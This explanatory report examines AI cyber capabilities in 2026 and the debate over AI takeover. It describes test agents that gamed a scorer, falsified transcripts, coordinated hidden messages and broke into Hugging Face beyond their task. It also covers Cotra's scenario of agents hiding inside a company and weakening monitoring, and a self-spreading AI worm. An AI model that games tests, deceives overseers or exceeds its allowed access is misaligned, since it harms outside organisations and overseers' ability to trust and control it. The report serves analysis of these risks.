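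Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect spending as well as ability, because Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save human time, which may be the scarcest resource for anyone with thousands of reports to check.

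The evidence therefore supports Anthropic on exploits, and the sceptics have a good case that its advantage in finding flaws was smaller. Exploits matter more for catastrophic risk, at least if Halstead and Righetti are right about worms. Some people argued that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and that its launch had not led to a disaster. A few weeks without one is very weak evidence, especially since a large attack may take months to prepare.

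Most of the parties had a commercial interest:

- Anthropic gained publicity, and after the free credits ran out it planned to charge partners about five times the price of its Opus models. Some critics dismissed the restricted release as a public relations move.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised restricted releases as "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*. OpenAI is a direct competitor, and in September it restricted the most advanced hacking abilities of its own Astra model.
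- Aisle sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that they don't need an exclusive model. XBOW's advice to use several models also suits a company that combines models into a product.
- Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, reported that models like Mythos had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. It sells protection against the attacks that such models make easier.

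AISI and Epoch AI had less at stake, though AISI depends on companies for early access to their models. The two organizations' results on exploits and multi-step attacks broadly agree with Anthropic's, which is a better reason to believe Anthropic's results than the company's own account.

### When more searching helps defenders

Even a large jump in ability does not necessarily favour attackers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the first increases help attackers and later ones help defenders in several kinds of conflict. Finding software flaws was one of their main examples.

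When both sides search very little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws. An attacker who finds one can usually use it, because the defender hasn't found it. When both sides search very thoroughly, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 flaws, that each side has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and that the two searches are independent. The average number of flaws that only the attacker finds is then

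100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

On this model, an AI system that raised both sides from 10% to 50% would make things much worse, and a better one that raised them to 99% would make them much better. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect a difficult period followed by an advantage for defenders. They cite the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of defence.

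The model is kinder to defenders than it looks, because an attacker may need only one flaw. At 99%, the chance that the attacker has at least one flaw to itself is still

1 − (1 − 0.99 × 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%.

Both sides would have to reach 99.9% before this fell to about 10%. New code also keeps adding flaws. But if both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. That is a good argument for programmes such as Glasswing.

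The most doubtful assumption is that defenders will invest as much as attackers. Microsoft and Google probably will. AISI also spent two weeks using several models to search its own research platform, and found a mistake in its cloud settings that would have let attackers impersonate other users. But a clinic with one part-time technician won't do anything similar, and whoever supplies its software may have gone out of business. The balance may therefore shift towards defenders for browsers but towards attackers for clinics.

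According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will depend on work that people still do better than AI, such as tasks that need niche skills, attacks on physical equipment, and the use of insiders. This might protect the power grid for longer than it protects office networks, because attacks on the grid depend heavily on such work.

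### The time it takes to patch

In practice, defenders lose most of their time between finding a flaw and fixing it, two steps that Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as roughly equivalent. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic paid experts to check serious reports by hand before sending them on. The experts' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 cases, and Anthropic said it might eventually have to relax these checks. That would get reports out faster but leave more of the checking to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

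A patch also creates a risk, because attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it in less than a day for two Linux flaws, costing under $1,000 for one and under $2,000 for the other.

An example with invented numbers shows who is most affected. Suppose that half of the remaining users install a patch every 10 days. If attackers need 14 days to write an exploit, the share of users still exposed when it is ready is

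2^(−14/10) ≈ 38%.

If attackers need one day, the share is

2^(−1/10) ≈ 93%.

For users who take 100 days instead of 10, the same calculation gives 91% and 99%. Faster exploits therefore do the most damage to reasonably careful organisations, which could previously patch before most attacks arrived. The slowest organisations were already exposed and mainly face more attackers.

Britain's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching that quickly is good advice for a company whose laptops update automatically, but a waterworks can rarely change its control software. Rushed updates can also cause outages, and old equipment may never get a patch. Such organisations can still disconnect machines from the internet, limit who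 can reach them, and keep the ability to run them by hand.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned about the cyber risks from advanced AI. The warning deserves some weight because intelligence agencies may know about attacks they can't discuss publicly, but outsiders can't check any secret evidence behind it.

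The National Academies compare the present to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. The comparison gives a rough idea of how long a bad transition might last. Large worms were common for about five years, until Microsoft and others improved their software and made updates automatic. But people now depend on computers far more, so five years of frequent attacks would do more harm.

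The National Academies also think that society's basic level of security has to rise quickly, and that this will take new incentives as well as new tools. They point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, which makes it hard for governments to decide how much to do. These points are "key takeaways" from an expert consultation, not formal findings.

### Open-weight models and the length of the head start

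Restricting a model helps only until attackers can get something similar. The National Academies expect controlled access and export controls on chips to delay attackers, but think these measures are unlikely to last. The main reason is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It had earlier cautioned that this gap might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, but it seems to have held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 dates from June and is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Moonshot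 published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months later.

About seven months after Glasswing began, anyone could therefore download a model roughly as good at multi-step attacks as the one Anthropic had withheld in April. Those seven months were longer than the four-month head start in Halstead and Righetti's survey. They were probably enough time to fix many of the flaws in major browsers and operating systems, whose users mostly get updates automatically, but they were too short for organisations that take years to replace a system. AISI's comparison covers only three ranges, however, and neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro could still be behind at writing exploits for well-protected software.

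The gap also helps defenders. Large software companies can normally use a better model than most criminals can, so they should be able to find many flaws first. This advantage depends on whether the companies use their months of lead time and whether attackers steal the better model.

### Cyber as an early sign of other dangers

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had national and global strategic importance. He thought biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks, and that serious risks from AI systems acting autonomously might come not long after.

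Amodei also used the argument to support a change in policy. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests. He now wanted independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

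His prediction assumes that the hacking ability came from general progress that will improve other dangerous abilities too. There is decent evidence for this. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI reached a similar view when GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in its tests.

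But improvements in coding help hacking far more directly than they help biology, where a person would still have to do the laboratory work. AI could therefore become dangerous in hacking years before it becomes equally dangerous in biology, or the biological danger might require different advances.

The connection to autonomy is closer. A system trying to escape its operators' control would need to get past security measures, and Mythos Preview is evidence that models are learning to do this. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model would try to escape, since people had told it to attack in these tests.

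Amodei has an interest in the conclusion, since regulation could burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. But the case for testing doesn't depend on his whole prediction. Two of the four tests would be worthwhile even if biological risks were a decade away, because models can already hack and companies let them act with little supervision.

As in his January essay, Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks. If Glasswing succeeds, that would be poor evidence that a seven-month head start would be enough for biology.

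## Agents that hacked an outside company, and the warning of an internet takeover, June to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set up programs for the agents to hack, and nobody had told them to attack another company, so the incident is evidence about what agents may try to do as well as what they can do. In September, Dario Amodei cited the incident when he warned that a swarm of more capable agents might take over the internet, but many security experts thought he was wrong.

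### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write an exploit for it. To prove that the exploit worked, the agent submits a piece of text hidden in the program. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the incident, said that roughly 30% to 40% of the agents' tasks were accidentally impossible, because the vulnerability wasn't serious enough to exploit. The agents' training had also made them keep trying when a task looked impossible. Some began looking for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to leave messages for one another.

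METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and this reasoning is the main evidence for what the agents "wanted" or "believed".

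Within four hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test, and they could have submitted those answers and passed. But the published description of ExploitGym mentions a check on how an agent got its answer, and the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI was using this check, so they spent the next few days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scoring worked.

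Coordinators divided up much of the work, and one sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the group information. Wijk and colleagues think this cooperation let the group reach milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

One agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems early on July 11, and hundreds of others soon dropped their work to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and went beyond their task, but thought it would help the group. By the next day they had run code on dozens of servers, taken full control of one, and gained administrator access to several clusters of machines, according to 80,000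 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. The attack had produced nothing that helped the agents fool the scorer.

The agents affected other outside organisations besides Hugging Face, and ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the total was higher than OpenAI first said. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive groups of agents that communicated secretly from May onwards, the last of which took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

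### What the investigators could establish

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But their methods for fooling the scorer also affected records that people would read. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

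The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. Their agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. That model had produced about 5% of the agents' activity, and according to Platformer, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

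Some experts blamed OpenAI's security. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that security around the test was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the incident negligence.

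They are probably right about the security, but better security would only have stopped the agents from getting out, without changing the training that led them to try. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that relying on secure test environments alone was a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months. AI companies therefore need to fix both the security and the training, and they know much more about how to fix the security.

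### Cotra's argument about a takeover

Cotra (2026) published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* two days after the investigators released their findings. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra's 50% was a measure of how far agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not the probability of a takeover. In the earlier cases, a single agent typically edited a test so that it would pass, or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days and tampered with records. Cotra thought that another jump of this size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company.

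Cotra soon added an explanation of what might follow. In the expanded version of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the argument has roughly five steps:

1. Agents set up copies of themselves that keep running inside the company without its knowledge.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring that could expose them.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company and the development of later models.
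5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these models, which lets the group seize "hard power".

Cotra thought the best agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She gave no date for the later steps, saying only that it "seems plausible" they would follow. The argument resembles Bostrom's 2014 scenario, in which a system hides its aims until people can no longer stop it, but it does not require a single superintelligent system at the start.

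One objection is that OpenAI had turned off some of its protections. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that the agents were in a hacking test without their safety classifiers, which are programs that watch for dangerous activity by a model and can block it. OpenAI's technical report says the protections on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

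If so, customers' agents would have found it much harder to do the same thing. But Cotra's scenario takes place inside an AI company, where staff may run models without the protections that customers get. A company that wants to measure how well a model can hack also has to let it hack. A classifier can also block an attack without removing the model's tendency to attempt one.

The objection is stronger against the second step. The agents in July didn't have to get past those classifiers, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents could defeat monitoring that was working properly. Cotra replies that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and easily could have if they had been focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. They might well have tried, but nobody knows how well they would have done.

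The figure "more than 50%" is misleading because it is based on progress in the agents' behaviour, while the later steps depend mostly on what companies and governments let AI control. A reader who takes it literally will probably think the hardest part is over, and nothing in the incident supports that.

In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Cotra called this a much bigger update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack, according to Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. This fits the argument, since its third and fourth steps depend on AI doing most of an AI company's work. That month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also said that a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

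### Amodei's warning

On September 12, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the July incident had hurt no one and done minimal economic damage. But he thought that a more capable swarm with a similar tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend could have been catastrophic. He worried that, 6 to 12 months later, such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

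News reports sometimes changed the numbers. The opening paragraph of *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) gave the period as half a year, and Ortutay put the damage at billions of dollars. Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do and did not predict that one would do it. The period he gave runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027, so it had not begun by early December 2026.

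Amodei's "hundreds of billions" presumably means at least $200 billion. That is more than Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit of $150 billion for the damage from a single worm, but they left out worms that can adapt to defences, as a swarm of agents could. So Amodei's figure is not absurd, though he gave no calculation for it.

Amodei also had a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. But Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whether or not competitors did the same. His motives don't show whether such a botnet is possible, and Karpf was mostly asking who should be in charge of slowing down.

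For the warning to come true, agents would have to reach a large share of the world's machines and find enough computing power to run on. They would have to keep running when their developer tried to stop them and survive others' efforts to remove them. They would also need a reason to do it, either their own or one given to them by a person. Amodei's essay is mainly about how to slow AI development, and it doesn't explain how agents would meet these conditions. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, told Sabin that the idea was "far-fetched" and that anyone can invent science fiction if they don't have to show how it would happen.

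Notch is right that Amodei left out the steps. Some look harder than others, and researchers had tested part of one in June.

### How much of the internet could agents reach?

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet's many networks use different technology, so an exploit that works on one often fails on another. The sizes of past botnets support this view. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer on Amodei's warning by the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reports that the Mirai botnet infected over 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and peaked at more than 600,000. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers.

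Three million is a lot of devices, but it equals only

3 million / 2 billion = 0.15%

of the world's computers, even before counting all the cameras and routers. To take over the "entire internet" in any literal sense, agents would have to do several hundred times better than all four botnets together.

They could do enormous damage with far less. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. Something similar happened by accident in 2024, when a security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices around the world. The company could fix its mistake, but attackers would presumably try to prevent a repair.

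AI also makes it easier to write a different attack for each kind of target. Sabin describes a worm that researchers at the company Calif built with AI's help, which could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. It seems to control accounts rather than whole machines, so it probably isn't an elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's sense, but it would reach a great many people. It is still a single attack on one product, and the product's maker can fix the flaw it uses.

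Dhamani thought it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. The variety of networks is a strong objection if the phrase means controlling most machines. But it could also mean being able to disrupt most of what people do online, and attacking a few shared suppliers might be enough for that. Amodei's damage figure is compatible with this weaker meaning.

### Computing power and the Toronto worm

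An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because the malware on each machine is small and simple. Agents need an AI model, which takes much more computing. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this dependence would give defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company can watch agents that use its commercial model and cut them off. Attackers can avoid this by using an open-weight model, but they have to pay for the computing.

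*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a University of Toronto study by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published in June 2026, tested a way to avoid both problems. The researchers built a worm that carried an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm took over a computer with a suitable processor, it ran the model there and used that computer to direct attacks from weaker machines, such as cameras, that couldn't run the model. Because the victims' computers ran the model, each new infection cost the attacker essentially nothing.

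Guan and colleagues released the worm in an isolated virtual network of Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices. Unlike WannaCry, which exploited the same flaw everywhere, this worm examined each machine and chose an attack to suit it, so no single patch would have stopped it. It reached half the network in about five days.

The test network was in some ways easy for the worm to spread through. It had no internal barriers, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, and they say that even basic barriers would have substantially limited the worm's spread. It also had common weaknesses, such as reused passwords and flaws for which patches existed but hadn't been installed. But the worm also lacked capabilities that an attacker would try to add. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and it didn't use zero-days or any of the most powerful models.

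The study largely answers the objection that attackers must pay for computing, but not a related one from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He told Ortutay that an internet takeover was "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places in the world can host them. He said he would worry more if there were even theoretical evidence that such a model could copy itself to other systems. The Toronto worm could copy itself, but it used a far smaller model than those he meant.

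Agents that spread through ordinary computers would therefore have to use small models, which are worse at hacking. Agents that use the best models have to stay in data centres, where a few companies can find them and switch them off. Amodei's swarm seems to need agents that can hack as well as the best models while running on ordinary computers. This may become possible as small models improve and consumer devices get better at running AI, but the Toronto worm doesn't show that it will happen within a year.

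Money is probably less of an obstacle than access. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test, a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If a break-in cost the same on real networks, a million of them would cost

1,000,000 × $168 = $168 million,

which is less than a thousandth of the damage Amodei described. A wealthy state could afford this easily. A runaway agent would first have to steal or earn the money, and anyone who bought that much computing from an AI company would attract attention.

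### Persistence and clean-up

The July agents had not established themselves anywhere OpenAI couldn't reach. Most stopped when their runs ended, and the attack soon slowed. In that sense they were much less persistent than Mirai. But the messages they left could outlast them, so later agents could continue a project without starting over. Their projects continued across several agents' runs, and Patel describes new groups that formed from the remains of earlier ones.

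Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, told Ortutay how agents might become harder to stop. An agent could arrange to run on another company's computers, either by paying for the service or by hiding from whoever was paying. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and it could hack more machines or look for money, such as Bitcoin. The rogue agents in the HACCA report would have to finance themselves in much the same way.

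Other people could still remove them. Whether a self-copying program survives depends on how many new machines each infected machine takes over before someone cleans it. Imagine that an infected machine takes over a new one every two days on average. If owners need ten days to find and clean a machine, each infection leads to

10 / 2 = 5

others, and the worm grows. If they need one day, each infection leads to only half a new one, and the worm dies out. So a slow worm gives defenders a real chance, and the Toronto worm was slow because it had to consult its model hundreds of times for each target. WannaCry, which doubled about every 70 minutes, would have given them less than two hours by the same measure. Guan and colleagues expect AI worms to get faster as hardware and models improve.

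Clean-up would also be as uneven as patching. Many people never check whether someone has hijacked their router, so a botnet could survive on neglected machines for a long time, as ordinary botnets already do.

But most of those machines couldn't run a model. In a design like the Toronto worm's, they would depend on a smaller number of infected computers with graphics processors, and defenders could concentrate on those. If they cleaned those computers, the remaining machines might still be infected but could no longer generate new attacks. A persistent botnet is therefore quite likely, but it would be much harder to build one that could keep generating new attacks across the whole internet during a determined clean-up.

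Jack Nelson, who is responsible for security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", since thousands of agents making decent decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption. This is a good argument that agents could do a lot of harm in a short time. It gives little reason to think they could persist, because defenders would have the AI companies' best models and most of the world's computing power while they cleaned up.

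### Why agents would build a botnet

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they showed no sign of targeting the internet for its own sake. The attack had begun to slow down once it stopped producing useful information. A similar but more capable swarm would presumably cheat more effectively, which might not require many computers. Amodei doesn't explain why it would build a botnet.

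Agents might take over machines because computing power is useful for almost any task. If they had to solve an impossible problem, they might collect machines to keep working on it, just as the July agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. They would then have a motive that nobody intended. But there is no record of agents doing this on a large scale, and it would be very strange if agents trying to score well on a task built a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

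Aguirre thought that an AI system might have no clear reason to hack a hospital, but that a person using AI could easily have one, such as ransom or political gain. Sabin reports that Google and Anthropic had just described several cases in which states and criminals used groups of agents to automate attacks. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that some attackers had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

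Most such people wouldn't want to take over everything either. Criminals rent out botnets and use them for extortion, and both work better if the internet keeps running and the criminals aren't a target for every police force. Someone who wanted destruction would be more dangerous. So would a government that released agents during a war and then lost control of them, since the agents might continue after the government wanted to stop.

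Amodei's warning looks too strong for the year he gave, if he meant the entire internet. The Toronto study makes a smaller attack quite believable, with AI-directed malware spreading through poorly protected networks for weeks and doing billions of dollars in damage. For the damage to reach hundreds of billions, the malware would probably also have to hit a few suppliers that most large organisations share.

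### From controlling computers to an existential outcome

Even a botnet as damaging as the one Amodei described would fall far short of ending humanity, because the survivors could rebuild, as they could after a trillion-dollar blackout. The botnet would also lose computers wherever the power went out.

To cause extinction or take permanent control, AI systems would need physical power that kept working after people began switching computers off. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) describes three ways they could get it: seizing existing weapons, building their own, or persuading or threatening armed forces into not fighting.

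Steckler thinks all three are much harder than people worried about AI tend to assume. As a company commander in the US military, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. Almost all of it would have kept working even if AI agents had controlled the whole internet and the power grid, because people operate it and most of it is not online. Even the drones that use AI today need people to switch them on or launch them.

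Building weapons would take factories, materials and time, and people would probably notice. Threats would have to be believable. They might be if the AI systems controlled nuclear weapons, for example, but the networks that control American nuclear weapons have few outside connections so far. A reader of Cotra's post listed other possibilities, including a biological weapon and a gradual handover in which people give AI systems everything the systems need. A biological weapon could kill without an army, but somebody would have to make it. If it killed nearly everyone, the AI systems would also need machines that could run power stations and make computer chips without human help.

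Cotra's argument relies on armies gradually handing control to AI. Agents wouldn't have to capture an offline tank if armies later replaced it with machines run by AI. Steckler replies that armed forces change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. This is a good reason to doubt that AI agents could seize military power within a year. It is less reassuring over twenty years, or in a war, when a losing army may hand over control much faster.

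Steckler also argues that so many unlikely things would have to happen that the worst outcomes are improbable. How improbable depends heavily on the numbers. If each of Cotra's five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

At 90% for each step, it would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Nobody has good estimates of these chances. The chances are also likely to change together, because a company that can't find hidden agents today will probably have more trouble finding better ones next year.

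Amodei's and Cotra's scenarios also require nearly opposite behaviour. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be impossible to miss, and governments would probably respond by restricting AI and disconnecting important systems. A takeover through an AI company would require agents to stay hidden for years while people gave them more responsibility. An AI system with a good chance of achieving such a takeover would have little reason to attempt the botnet. A botnet attack might also make the takeover less likely, because armies would be much more reluctant to rely on AI.

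Whether control of computers could become control of people therefore depends largely on decisions that governments have yet to make. They can require a person to launch each weapon, keep nuclear command off shared networks, and buy equipment that works without a particular company's model. They can do all of this without finding out whether an AI system has hidden aims, which is much harder.

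## Attacks and worst cases in late 2026: what security experts put first

In September, Amodei warned that agents might be able to take over the internet in 2027. In the autumn of 2026, attackers were already using AI agents to break into companies and governments, mostly through weaknesses defenders had known about for years. Many security experts thought these attacks deserved more attention than the worst cases. AI's role in that autumn's events was sometimes unclear, since several of the most alarming ones have no proven connection to it.

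### Break-ins by AI agents

The most autonomous case appears in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report that the Google Threat Intelligence Group published on November 16. Russian-speaking hackers built a system, which Google calls exploit_agent, that studies patches for widely used software to work out which flaws they fix, then writes and launches exploits for those flaws. Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). In the 2025 espionage campaign, people still approved the main steps. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July, like exploit_agent, worked without human help, but nobody had sent them to attack anyone.

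People wrote exploit_agent and set it running. Data on one of its servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, and people may well have chosen those targets. Google used comments in the code to identify the hackers as Russian speakers, but didn't name a group or government. Otto doesn't say how many victims there were or estimate the damage, so the case is much better evidence of what AI can do than of how much harm it is doing.

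Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may explain part of the rise, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws, and one month is little evidence of a trend. Many AI-written exploits are useless. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

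Many more attackers seem to be using ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the program's agents carry out the steps. Its developer said it was for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In some intrusions, they went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

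In another case, ARTEX users attacked customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, but it is unclear how many accounts they accessed. According to the FBI's alert of November 13, the attack gave them access to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. In the text that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced six days later, they had only attempted to sign in to those accounts, so some or all of the attempts may have failed.

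Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer denied responsibility for the crimes and made ARTEX unavailable on October 8, but other people already had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it is good evidence that removing the original did little to stop the tool from spreading.

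The FBI broadened its warning on December 5 to cover other tools of this kind. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for what nearly everyone else calls AI, so the title doesn't mean that criminals have the superintelligence Bostrom wrote about. ThreatRoundup notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs.

Switzerland's cyber agency, the NCSC, announced its first confirmed cases on November 24. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reported that every attack known at that point had succeeded. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency hasn't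 explained why the count changed.

The four-in-five success rate is probably too high, because victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The attackers got into the operators' IT systems, but that doesn't mean they could control pumps or circuit breakers, and nobody reported a major disruption. Schütz said that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, according to Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*. This is true but only mildly comforting, since the flaw can be as simple as a default password.

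Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The AI agents search more thoroughly than people do, learn from failed attempts at once and cost little to run. They are also noisy on a network and so easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier. Italy's response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, so an organisation that detects them may still do so too late.

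The agencies disagree somewhat about how much these programs help attackers. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. The British agency says the tools inside the programs give a typical attacker nothing new. Both can be right if the programs mainly let less skilled attackers do what typical attackers already could, and let typical attackers attack many more victims.

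### The supermarket freezers

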